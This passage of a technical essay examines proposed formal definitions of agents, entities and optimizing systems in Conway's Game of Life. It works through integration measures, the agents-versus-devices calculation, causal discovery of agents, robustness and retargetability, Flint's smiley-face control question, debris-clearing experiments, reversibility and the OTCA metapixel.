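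We could therefore require some production and destruction in addition to closure. That would exclude the block, but the blinker would pass because it has two births and two deaths at every step. Meeting these requirements doesn't make the glider an agent either. It keeps going only where its surroundings allow it, and it moves the same way whether debris or empty space lies ahead.

The method also needs someone to pick out the glider first. Beer traced its network by following a lone glider on an empty board. A note on LocalCharts describes the general problem as proving theorems about systems that maintain themselves for a while inside a larger system. It argues that splitting Life into two interacting parts, the glider and everything else, doesn't work. One difficulty is that a fixed set of cells can't follow a moving glider, and many histories contain no glider.

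### How much a pattern determines its own future

The preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) looks for something between persistence and agency. It compares how much a pattern's own state and its surroundings each determine what the pattern becomes.

A single cell's present state affects its next state only when exactly two neighbours are live, which is the case in 28 of the 256 possible surroundings, or 11 percent. The preprint expresses this as entropy, the uncertainty about the cell's next state given its surroundings, which is one bit in those 28 cases and zero in the others. A pattern is most self-determining when its surroundings leave many outcomes open and its own state strongly favours one of them.

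For larger patterns, the preprint tries every arrangement of the surrounding cells, about one million to seventeen million cases per pattern. It then checks whether a different pattern in the same surroundings could have made a different transition. For the glider's change from one of its two shapes to the other, a different transition was possible in only 32 of 32,800 cases. The entropy is about 0.011 bits, so by this measure the surroundings almost entirely determine the transition. The entropy of the reverse change is 0.065 bits. Only one transition, from a pattern shaped like the L Tetris piece to a blinker, counts as self-determined, although the inequality printed for it contradicts the preprint's criterion.

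These numbers depend on a list of patterns that someone chose. An alternative counts only if it starts from one listed pattern and ends in another, so a longer list could raise the glider's score. The preprint doesn't claim to have found an agent. It treats self-determination as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and it notes a tension between the two, because a system whose state determined everything it did next would have the highest possible self-determination but nothing left to decide.

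### Patterns that hold together

Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani use probabilities to decide which cells belong together. In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, a pattern can include cells from several time steps, and different cells at each step, so it can move. Let $A$ be a set of such cells, $x_A$ the states that the pattern gives them, and $\pi$ a division of $A$ into two or more parts. The pattern's integration with respect to this division is

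$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_A) = \log_2 \frac{p(x_A)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}.$$

The value for a division of the pattern is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. The pattern is an entity if the value is positive for every division. The smallest value measures how well the pattern holds together, because it comes from the division whose parts are most weakly associated.

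Christiano's two sensor readings are the simplest example. The pattern "A fires, and B fires 100 steps later" has two parts, so it can be divided in only one way. With his figures, its integration is $\log_2(0.0001/0.000001)$, or about 6.6 bits, and the two readings form an entity even though nothing between them belongs to it.

The definition requires a probability for every pattern, and the rule of Life doesn't provide one. Suppose each cell starts live with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The five live cells of a glider at step 0 then have zero integration however we divide them, so they aren't an entity, and we have to follow the glider for at least one step.

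Take the five cells that are live at step 1, together with the 21 cells at step 0 whose states are enough to guarantee them. The starting cells are independent, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi = -\sum_{b \in \pi} \log_2 P(\text{later cells in } b \mid \text{starting cells in } b).$$

This is zero only if the starting cells in every part guarantee the later cells in the same part. That never happens for the glider, because its five later cells depend on overlapping sets of neighbours, and if we remove any one of the 21 starting cells, the rest no longer guarantee the result. So the glider qualifies, although its integration is at most 0.15 bits. Splitting off a single dead cell gives this value, because the other cells leave a 10 percent chance that the cell is live, which would change the result.

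Empty space also qualifies as an entity. For any cell, let the pattern consist of seven of its neighbours, dead at step 0, and the cell itself, dead at step 1. With at most one live neighbour, the cell has to be dead at step 1. If we leave out one of the seven, the cell and its two unspecified neighbours have a one in a thousand chance of all starting live, in which case the cell survives. The value for this division is only about 0.0014 bits, but it is positive, as it is for every other division. An empty board is therefore full of overlapping entities. We could exclude them by requiring a higher score, but we would have to choose the threshold, and the scores change with the density of the starting board.

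The criterion can also reject a stable object because we included one cell too many. One example is the pattern made up of a block and the twelve dead cells around it at step 0, followed by the same block at step 1. If one of the four live cells had been dead at step 0, the other three would have formed an L, which also turns into a block. The rest of the pattern therefore doesn't depend on that cell, so we can split it off, and the pattern isn't an entity. The same pattern without that cell is an entity.

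After we find an entity, we still don't know whether it does anything. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) draws on this work to address that question. The best-known definitions of agency start instead with a system that an observer is trying to predict.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting a system. When we take the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational, ascribe beliefs and goals to it, and work out what it ought to do. The physical stance is better for a thrown stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The intentional stance is much easier to use when predicting a good chess program.

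Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They observe a sequence of inputs and outputs and consider two kinds of explanation. A device maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually chooses the output that serves it best. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the devices give to the observed outputs, weighted by the prior probability of each device, and let $M_g$ be the same for agents. If both kinds of explanation start with a probability of one half, Bayes' theorem gives

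$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze with four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle responds only to its last move and what is directly in front of it. That makes 24 situations and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible tables of fixed responses, and they also allow for devices that respond at random. Under the agent explanation, the triangle knows the whole maze and has one of four possible goals, one for each balloon. At each step it takes a best move with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$.

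The table shows how badly each explanation predicted the moves, as the negative natural logarithm of their probability. Lower is better.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
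| Changes its goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

For the direct route to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that changes its goal counts as an agent only if the model allows agents to change goals. Otherwise the agent explanation scores 92.14, which is worse than the non-agent explanation.

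The random triangle has a 92 percent probability of being a device, which means only that the device explanation is less bad than the one alternative in the calculation. Guessing at random among four moves would score $100 \ln 4$, or about 138.6, which is better than both explanations.

A glider shows how much depends on the list of goals. Suppose we count its displacement every four steps as one move, with the four diagonals as the possible moves, and watch it make $T$ moves in the same direction across an empty board. The glider is always in the same situation, so the formula for devices becomes

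$$M_d = \frac{3!\,T!}{(T+3)!} = \frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}.$$

For the agents, we use four goals, which are to get as far as possible in each of the four directions. Only one of them fits, and it contributes nearly everything:

$$M_g \approx \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

After $T$ moves, the odds in favour of an agent are therefore about $(T+2)(T+3)/24$. After 25 moves they are 31.5 to 1, which is a 97 percent probability that the glider is an agent. The same 25 moves would have given a probability of 11 percent if we had started with 1,000 equally likely goals, only one of which was served by moving in this direction.

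Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to an observer, and call it "relative" in the title. They also discuss a less arbitrary choice, following Solomonoff, in which every computable device is considered and those with shorter programs get more weight. But the devices then include a version of any agent, written as a program that contains a general planner and a goal. The planner adds only a fixed length to the program, so the agent explanation can never be favored by more than a fixed factor. Penalizing programs for their running time weakens this effect, but the penalty applies to planning done by devices and not to planning in the agent explanation, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a larger penalty for complicated goals.

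They first assume "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs. We supplied these for the glider when we decided to watch its position every four steps. For an eater, we might take the arrival of gliders as the input and the eater's shape as the output, or we might treat the eater as part of a larger machine whose output is an empty region of the board. These two descriptions of the same cells suggest different goals.

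### Systems that would have done something else

Orseau's method uses only a system's actual behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this can't distinguish purpose from accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets the best price, by contrast, would have chosen another if its customers had been different. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

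Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, 0.30. When the experimenters move the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, these figures change places. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will now go left.

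In the causal model, $D$ is the mouse's choice, $X$ its position and $U$ whether it gets the cheese. Each of these variables also has a mechanism, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on the others. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ the slipperiness of the ice and $\tilde{U}$ the usual location of the cheese. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, change one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
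2. For each arrow from one mechanism $\tilde{W}$ to another $\tilde{V}$, check whether $\tilde{V}$ still responds when $W$ no longer affects anything further on, and whether it stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything. If both are true, mark the arrow as terminal.
3. Where a terminal arrow runs from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$, label $W$ a utility and $V$ a decision.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

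The arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule passes both tests. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because a mouse whose position made no difference to its chances of cheese would ignore how slippery the ice was. So the algorithm finds one agent, whose decision is $D$ and whose utility is $U$. It does not count the mouse's position as a utility, because the mouse cares about its position only for the sake of the cheese.

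Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the algorithm recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change, and another is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments will reveal ideal agents in a system that already contains them. It doesn't show that the algorithm will produce a sensible diagram for a system without such agents, such as one whose parts are only partly adaptive. Even with ideal agents, the algorithm can count them wrongly, because it merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share the same utility.

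By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone reverses the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the reversal would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that an AI system usually isn't an agent once its training has ended, but that the training process that produced it is.

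The results for Life are similar. A glider does not turn aside when we put an eater in its path, so it isn't an agent, even if "it wants to go south-east" predicts its movement well. Gosper's gun isn't an agent either. But Gosper's team was looking for a pattern that grows forever, and under a different rule they would presumably have looked for a different pattern. The gun and the team together therefore adapt, so they count as an agent in the same way as the thermostat and its designers. A gun that forms by chance on a random board has no such history, even if its cells are identical.

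### Variables and interventions

The algorithm needs a list of variables, and its answer depends on that list. If the list includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the algorithm identifies the position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on it. The number of agents can depend on it too. They analyse a learning system in which one component, the actor, chooses actions on the advice of another, the critic. The algorithm finds two agents with different utilities when all the variables are included, but only one when some are left out. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

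The list also has to distinguish ordinary variables from mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this requirement because adding mechanism variables can change whether an agent is found, even when the model is essentially the same. The paper instead uses ordinary causal models and measures how accurately we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal, which gives a matter of degree. This is closer to Dennett, who treats the intentional stance as a method of prediction, and nobody has to say in advance which variables are utilities. The method still starts from a model that someone has already divided into variables.

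The distinction between variables and mechanisms is especially hard to draw on a Life board. A mechanism could be the update rule, but then every experiment changes the laws of physics, and a glider usually falls apart under different laws before it could adapt to anything. A mechanism could instead be an arrangement of cells, such as a wall of still lifes that determines where a passing glider ends up, but those cells are part of the same state as the glider, and the rule treats them the same way.

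The experiments also need an experimenter outside the world, who sets cells directly to change one variable while holding all the others fixed. The result is one of Oesterheld's lawless histories. Within Life, something can change a cell only by being next to it, and an experimenter made of cells would also disturb much else.

Since Life can run any computation, somebody could build the mouse, the ice and the cheese out of gliders, along with a learning program for the mouse. The mouse would adapt when the cheese moved, so by Kenton's definition the board would contain an agent. To run the test, though, we would have to know which gliders carry the mouse's choice and which patterns represent the cheese. The builder could tell us, but someone who found the board without the builder's notes would have to work out what the gliders were computing before looking for a mouse.

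## Agents as patterns that steer the world

To find out whether the mouse adapts, an experimenter has to change its surroundings without changing the mouse. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) proposes doing this in Life by putting the same pattern on many different boards and seeing where each board ends up. Someone still has to choose the pattern, so the boundary problem remains, but nobody has to pick out variables, inputs or outputs.

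The post builds on an essay by Alex Flint, who defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. The post compares the eater to this ball and counts it as an optimizing system. It doesn't count the glider, which it compares to a satellite that doesn't return to its old orbit after something deflects it, or the block, which it compares to a bottle cap that only stays in one piece.

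### Putting a pattern on a board

A pattern, in the post's terms, is a state of the whole infinite grid, written as a function from pairs of integers to true (live) or false (dead). The agent is a pattern $p$ with finitely many live cells. Its environment, called a context, is another pattern $c$. A third pattern, the mask $m$, marks the cells that the agent will fill. Instantiation combines the three:

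$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) \text{ is true,} \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The default mask covers every live cell of $p$ and all their neighbours. For a glider, the mask is the same 22 cells that Beer assigned to it, and for the seven-cell eater it has 28 cells. The contents of the mask are a structure in Oesterheld's sense.

A property $P$ is a set of states. A board achieves $P$ if it reaches a state in $P$ at some step, and it fixes $P$ if it stays in $P$ from some step onwards. In the central definition, $p$ is robust for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, the board that starts as $c(p)$ achieves $P$.

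For the eater, let each context in $C$ contain only a glider heading towards it, and let $P$ have a single member, the board with only the eater on it. The eater absorbs the glider and recovers, so it is robust for $P$ within $C$. This holds only for gliders on a particular diagonal, as a reader pointed out after the post first claimed it for any spaceship travelling towards the eater.

Contexts differ only at the first step, but they can contain trouble that arrives later, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after a thousand steps. This keeps the experimenter out of the world, although it leaves out some experiments. Another reader observed that a block recovers if we delete any one of its live cells, but not if we add a live cell next to it. An extra cell at a corner, for example, turns the block into a different still life called a boat:

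```
step 0    step 1
O O .     O O .
O O .     O . O
. . O     . O .
```

Neither experiment is possible with the default mask, which always restores the block's four cells and clears the ring around them.

The basin of attraction of $p$ and $P$ is the largest set of contexts within which $p$ is robust for $P$. The eater's basin contains the glider boards and many others, including boards where a lone live cell far from the eater dies at the next step. No algorithm can compute basins in general. If $p$ has no live cells and the only state in $P$ is the empty board, the basin consists of all the boards that eventually die out, and we saw earlier that no algorithm can identify these in general.

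The definition of robustness doesn't require the pattern to survive, because the mask plays no role after the first step. A glider on the right lane can destroy a block and itself, leaving nothing behind. The block is then robust for the empty board in the same sense that the eater is robust for the board with only the eater. If we think an agent has to survive after it succeeds, we have to add that condition, along with some way to recognize the agent later.

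### From behaviour to a goal

Suppose $p$ is robust for $P$, and $Q$ is a larger property that contains every state in $P$. Any board that achieves $P$ also achieves $Q$, so $p$ is robust for $Q$ too. The eater is therefore robust for all of these properties within the glider contexts:

- the eater is alone on the board;
- there are no gliders;
- there are fewer than eight live cells;
- there is at least one live cell.

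The eater's behaviour fits both "wanting" to stay intact and "wanting" to clear the grid of gliders. It also fits goals that nobody would think of ascribing to it. More experiments can show that the eater fails to achieve a small property in some contexts, but they can never favour that property over a larger one that contains it, because every success for the small property is also a success for the larger one.

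The post looks for the smallest property for which the pattern is robust within $C$, which it calls a minimal property. It relates this to a behavioral objective, the goal a system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior in a range of situations. If size means the number of states, the eater's minimal property contains only the board with just the eater. For a still life surrounded by other still lifes that don't affect it, the minimal property contains a separate board for every context, since each board stays the same. This is a sensible way to represent a pattern that steers nothing.

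Other cases are less satisfactory. A blinker on an empty board reaches both of its phases, so it has two minimal properties with one state each. A lone glider has infinitely many, one for each state on its path. We could require the board to fix the property instead of achieving it. The blinker then has a single minimal property, which contains both phases. The glider has none, because we can always remove the earliest state on its path from a property it fixes, and it will still fix what remains.

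The result also depends on how we measure size. The post considers several measures, which disagree widely, and doesn't settle on one. Counting states doesn't work because there are only countably many finite patterns, so "the eater and one glider somewhere" has as many states as "any finite pattern at all", even though it is a narrower target. Another candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies the property. But the property that contains every board has one of the shortest programs, and every pattern achieves it, so by this measure every pattern would have the same empty goal. One reader suggested using entropy from physics, the logarithm of the number of states. This works on a finite board, where halving the number of states makes a target one bit smaller.

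Without a measure of size, it is also hard to say which patterns are optimizing systems. The post originally counted the empty board as one, because small groups of live cells added to it die out and leave it empty again. But the same is true of every finite pattern. If we add a lone live cell far from a gun or a block, the cell dies at the next step and the pattern carries on as before. The post was later corrected, since a definition that includes all of these patterns isn't very interesting.

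One reader didn't mind including everything. If two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide, they will do so whatever people on Earth are doing, so the universe as a whole robustly achieves the collision. The reader proposed treating the planets and the people as independent systems, because neither can affect the other before the planets collide. A lone cell and a distant eater would be independent for the same reason. But separating systems this way requires knowing where one ends and the next begins, which the definitions were meant to let us assume.

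### Changing the target

Flint also asks whether a small change could give an optimizing system a different target. The post defines a pattern $p$ as retargetable for a set of properties $G$ if there is a set of contexts $C$ such that, for every property $P_i$ in $G$, some small change to $p$ produces a pattern $p_i$ that is robust for $P_i$ within $C$.

One example is a glider gun in the middle of the board. Each of the four goals is to have a glider in a different quadrant, and rotating the gun switches from one goal to another. The contexts contain only still lifes that are out of the way of the gun and its gliders. A rotation is a small change if we measure it by the length of its description, but a large one if we count cells, because nearly every live cell of the gun has to move.

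A pattern that implements a Turing machine is a better example. Let the machine compute a function $f$, and let $P_x$ contain the boards whose output tape shows $f(x)$. We can change the target from one $P_x$ to another just by writing a different $x$ on the input tape, which is a small change by every measure in the post.

Retargetability is easy to achieve if we allow very few contexts. On an otherwise empty board, a block is robust for the property "there is a block exactly here and nothing else". If we move the block, it is robust for the corresponding property at its new location. A block is therefore retargetable for infinitely many goals, none of which involves steering. So the definition is only interesting if $C$ is large or the goals are hard to reach.

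The opposite extreme is a device that can reach almost any goal but tolerates almost no disturbance. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how fifteen gliders on an empty board can build any pattern that glider collisions can produce. The distances between the gliders encode the instructions. LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser* describes the machinery that reads such instructions and explains that the finished pattern ends up alone in an empty universe. Retargeting the device only requires moving a few gliders, which changes few cells. But the new distance may be enormous, and a description of the change has to contain the whole blueprint. A stray glider in the wrong place would presumably ruin the construction.

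The post suggests that robustness and retargetability conflict in general. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in the environment may make that change, and the pattern will no longer reach the old target. For instance, the Turing machine isn't robust in contexts that alter its input tape. This is plausible in Life, where the tape consists of cells that any passing glider can hit. But the definitions don't rule out a machine with a well-protected tape, and the post leaves open how large the trade-off is.

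### The control question

In 2021 Flint asked how much of the world a small pattern could steer. His grid has $10^{30}$ rows and $10^{30}$ columns. We choose the starting states of the cells in a $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ square in the top left corner, without seeing the other cells, which start in random states. The control question is whether we can choose our cells' states so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps.

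We would control only one cell in $10^{20}$. Under the 2021 definitions, Flint is asking for a pattern that is robust for a very small property within a very large set of contexts. Time isn't the main obstacle, because influence can travel at one cell per step and so could cross the grid in about $10^{30}$ steps.

Some boards in Life have no possible predecessor, so nothing can lead to them. Flint saw that such targets would make the answer to his question no for a trivial reason, so he asks only for a board close to the target.

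He also gives a counting argument. The whole grid has $2^{10^{60}}$ possible states, but our region has only $2^{10^{40}}$. For any given surroundings, each starting state of our region leads to exactly one final state of the grid, so nearly all final states are out of reach. Nearly all targets remain out of reach even if we accept final states that differ from them in up to 1 percent of cells. Only about $2^{0.08 \times 10^{60}}$ boards are that close to any given board, so the boards close to a reachable one are still a negligible fraction of the total. Flint therefore also requires the target to have a short description. A smiley face has one, while a typical board has no description much shorter than a list of its cells.

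Other difficulties come from unlucky surroundings. One reader imagined an exact copy of our region in the opposite corner, turned by 180 degrees, with everything else empty. Life's rule applies equally to both copies, so the board stays symmetric forever and can never show an upright smiley face. Another reader asked what would happen if the random part contained a rival trying to draw something else. Flint's amended question requires success for only 99 percent of the possible surroundings.

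Rivals of this kind should be extremely rare. A particular arrangement of $n$ cells appears at a given place with probability $2^{-n}$, so a random grid of $10^{60}$ cells can be expected to contain it at least once only if $n$ is below $\log_2 10^{60}$, or about 199. A pattern of that size would fill a box of about fourteen by fourteen cells, which is probably much too small for anything intelligent.

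### Whether the solution has to be intelligent

Flint thought that an AI might be able to control a region of Life much larger than itself. A machine built from Life's logic gates could detect its surroundings, work out what to do, and rebuild itself further along as it advanced. He then hypothesized that any pattern that gains such control does so through perception, cognition and action of a recognizably AI-like kind. He excluded exploding stars, which also affect large regions, by requiring that the pattern could produce any simple arrangement, not just one.

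If this is right, we could define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. Measures of intelligence usually compare an agent's observations with its actions, but a pattern in Life has no clearly marked channels for either. Influence is well defined for any pattern, even if it is hard to predict.

Several readers doubted the hypothesis. One mentioned trees and bacteria, which began small and have transformed the Earth without anything we would normally call cognition. Flint replied that he saw no fundamental difference between these and a future AI in this respect, and that he had nearly called his idea the life hypothesis. A reader then objected that he was using "AI" in a very unusual sense. Flint answered that a robot that could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium would deserve to be called an AI. Such a broad meaning makes the hypothesis easier to defend but much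 less informative about intelligence.

A more specific objection is that the pattern itself wouldn't need any intelligence, though finding the method it uses might take a great deal. The designer knows the rule and the probabilities of the starting states. A random board soon settles into what Life enthusiasts call ash, debris that consists mostly of small still lifes and oscillators and looks statistically the same everywhere. If there is any way to clear the ash, the same method should work across the whole grid. The designer could build that method into the starting pattern, with simple machines that keep track of their coordinates and stop in the right places to form the face.

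Flint replied that our universe's matter is also spread fairly evenly on large scales, yet a small device would seem to need something like AI to rearrange the cosmos. He asked what would make Life different. The question is fair, but it isn't evidence for his hypothesis, because nobody has shown that a simple replicator couldn't rearrange our universe too.

One reader suggested a harder test that counts a system as an AI if it could succeed even when it had to learn the rule or discover regularities in its surroundings. Instead of making every cell random, we could draw the surroundings from a simplicity prior, which favours boards that short programs can generate. The grid might then contain many kinds of order that the designer couldn't anticipate in detail, so a fixed method would be more likely to fail. Flint's original version doesn't test for this ability, and his definition excludes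 some systems that have it, such as a very capable AI whose goal is to affect the future as little as possible.

### Clearing the debris

Any solution, intelligent or not, has to get through the ash. Most patterns fall apart when something hits them, and their remains become more ash. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a forum for Life enthusiasts, a member called itaibn reported a promising accident. Something had set off a chain of destruction among some glider guns, but one gun survived, and its gliders gradually cut a path through the debris.

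itaibn followed this up with simulations, which others had not yet confirmed and which involved no statistical tests. Streams with one glider every 200 or every 1,000 steps seemed to make progress, in some runs for 10,000 cells. Faster streams, with a glider every 30 or 100 steps, seemed to fail. Eaters sometimes blocked the path, and regular growths known as crystals sometimes crept back along it towards the source. An attempt to widen the path by alternating between two lanes looked successful at first, but further experiments showed that it didn't work.

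Lengthening the path by one cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps at one glider every 200 steps. At that rate, a path across Flint's grid would take about $4 \times 10^{33}$ steps. But clearing the whole grid one path at a time would take more than $10^{62}$ steps, even with paths ten cells wide, so the machines would have to multiply and work in parallel.

Another member of the forum pointed out that a self-copying cleaner wouldn't have to be reliable, as long as it failed less than half the time. Suppose each attempt to make a copy either succeeds, with probability $q$, or destroys the machine. The expected number of machines after one attempt is $2q$, so on average the population grows if $q$ is above one half. It may still die out by bad luck. The probability $s$ that all the descendants of one machine eventually fail satisfies

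$$s = (1-q) + q s^2,$$

because either the first attempt fails, or it succeeds and both lines die out later. For $q$ above one half, the relevant solution is $s = (1-q)/q$. With $q = 0.6$, a single machine's line dies out two times in three. But if we start with twelve machines and their fates are independent, all twelve lines die out with a probability of only $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8 percent. That would be good enough for Flint's 99 percent, provided the survivors also draw the face.

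The same member sketched how a cleaner might work. It would set off a small reaction next to each spot that had to be empty and wait for a glider to come back. If none arrived on time, it would return to clearing the path and then start the test again. The machine would perceive in a minimal sense, since what it did would depend on what was there. It would not learn, and someone could write its whole procedure in advance. If such a machine counts as AI-like, Flint's hypothesis may well be true of Life, but the hypothesis is then compatible with the objection that a simple, hard-coded machine would be enough.

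The member who sketched the procedure doubted that it would work, because random ash contains so many different objects that explosions might undo the progress. Other experiments also gave reason for doubt. One hobbyist fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes and found that the collisions made more ash than they removed, so a column of ash grew back towards the source.

In late 2021, Dave Greene, the co-author of the textbook on Life, cited experiments from that October and wrote that a mechanism for clearing space looked much more likely than it had a year earlier, though it was not entirely proven and would never be foolproof. The search was still going on in the summer of 2026, when a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another thread on the enthusiasts' forum, mentioned a member who was looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. That day, the member had found a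 way for a block to absorb two of these spaceships, which are larger than gliders and travel along rows or columns.

### Worlds that cannot forget

Even if a machine could clear debris in Life, we would learn less from it about our universe than it seems, because Life can erase information. Many different boards lead to the same next board, so a machine can turn a region of random debris into empty space without leaving any trace of what was there. As far as we know, the laws of physics don't permit this because they are reversible, which means a complete description of the present determines the past as well as the future. Someone who tidies a room in our universe always increases the disorder somewhere else.

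We can work out what reversibility would do to the control question. Let the grid have $N = 10^{60}$ cells, of which we control $n = 10^{40}$. Once we have chosen our pattern, the surroundings can be in any of $2^{N-n}$ states. Under a reversible rule, different starting states always lead to different final states, so these all produce different boards. If we accept a smiley face with up to 1 percent of its cells wrong, only about $2^{0.08N}$ boards qualify. The fraction of surroundings for which we succeed is therefore at most about

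$$\frac{2^{0.08N}}{2^{N-n}} \approx 2^{-0.92 \times 10^{60}}.$$

So no pattern, however intelligent, can turn every possible starting point into a smiley face, because there are far fewer smiley faces than starting points. Agents in a reversible world can reshape their surroundings only if these start out orderly, as ours did. Readers of Flint's post made the same point about our universe, where a random starting state would have maximum entropy and leave an AI no order to use.

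Reversible cellular automata are easy to construct. One method makes each cell's next state depend on the last two steps. If $x_t$ is the board at step $t$ and $F$ is any rule, including Life's, we can set

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t) + x_{t-1} \pmod 2.$$

To run this backwards, we calculate $x_{t-1} = x_{t+1} + F(x_t) \pmod 2$, so two successive boards determine the entire past.

Life also lacks anything like the conservation of energy or matter. A glider gun produces live cells forever and uses nothing up, so a machine that draws a smiley face doesn't need to collect materials. In our universe, conservation laws make some targets impossible. For example, an agent, however skilled, can't turn a neutral region into one that contains only negative charges unless the positive charges can go elsewhere.

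Critters is a reversible automaton with a conservation law. It divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and shifts the division by one cell diagonally after every step. A block with exactly two live cells stays the same. In any other block, all four cells change state, and if three of them were live, the block also turns by 180 degrees. In each case, the number of dead cells after the step equals the number of live cells before it. The total number of live cells is therefore the same every two steps, so over two steps a pattern can gain live cells only if the rest of the grid loses as many.

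A participant in the forum thread on ash observed that living things use the structure in their non-living environment, whereas a replicator in Life first has to remove whatever is there. Designs that succeed in Life may therefore be poor models of how organisms spread. If every design fails, that may be because Life's patterns are unusually fragile.

A reader of Flint's post thought that physical universality was more relevant to his question than the ability to run any computation. A computer in Life can calculate anything computable, but it may have no way to impose the answer on the rest of the grid. Dominik Janzing called a cellular automaton physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its states, we can set up the cells outside, without knowing what the region contains, so that the region undergoes that transformation after some number of steps.

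Life is not physically universal, because some patterns have no predecessor and so can't be produced by any surroundings. Other patterns have predecessors but still can't be built. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, lists one that Salo and Törmä discovered in 2022, which fits in a box of 22 by 28 cells. Any board that leads to this pattern in one step must already contain it, so it must have been there from the start. An agent in Life that valued the pattern could protect existing copies but couldn't make new ones.

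Luke Schaeffer constructed a reversible, physically universal automaton in 2014. This doesn't contradict the calculation above. In Janzing's definition, the surroundings control a finite region, so they have unlimited room to store the disorder they remove from it. Flint's small square would have to control a far larger world and would have far too little room to store the disorder it removed.

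## Deciding which computations a world contains

If somebody built the mouse, the ice and the cheese out of gliders, as we imagined earlier, the mouse would exist only as part of a computation. We couldn't recognise it by its shape, because another builder could run the same program on a different arrangement of cells. Anyone who cares about such a mouse, or about minds or programs, therefore needs a rule for deciding when cells are running a particular computation.

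### Life inside Life

Enthusiasts have built patterns that each simulate a single cell of Life. The best known is the OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due finished in 2006. It occupies a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells and takes 35,328 steps to simulate one step of an ordinary cell. Each metapixel exchanges signals with its eight neighbours, counts how many are on, and switches itself on or off by the rule of Life. Spaceships fill the inside of a metapixel that is on, so a grid of metapixels looks like an ordinary Life board when viewed from far enough away.

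A board of metapixels can contain a simulated glider, made of five metapixels that are on. It moves one metapixel (2,048 cells) diagonally every 141,312 steps, or one cell every 69 steps, whereas an ordinary glider moves one cell every four steps. The machinery of each metapixel stays where it is, so nothing travels across the board with the simulated glider.

The five-by-five window we used for counting would miss a simulated glider, which is not a glider at the base level, but would find gliders among the signals inside the metapixels' machinery. We could write a second counter that reads metapixels instead of cells, but then we would have to decide how to add the two counts. A simulated glider is worth as much as an ordinary one if it scores 1 for every base-level step, but only 1/35,328 as much if it scores 1 for every simulated step. Metapixels can also simulate a board of metapixels,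 where each cell of the innermost world is about 4.2 million base cells wide and takes 1.25 billion base steps to update. The rule of Life doesn't determine which of these levels matters.

We can at least state exactly what makes this a simulation. Let $D$ be a decoder that reads off which metapixels are on. For every board $s$ of working metapixels at the start of a cycle,

$$D\big(d^{35328}(s)\big) = d\big(D(s)\big).$$

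We get the same result whether we run the board for 35,328 steps and then decode it, or decode it first and then apply the rule once. This could be a general definition of running a computation if we knew which decoders to allow.

### Reading any program into a glider

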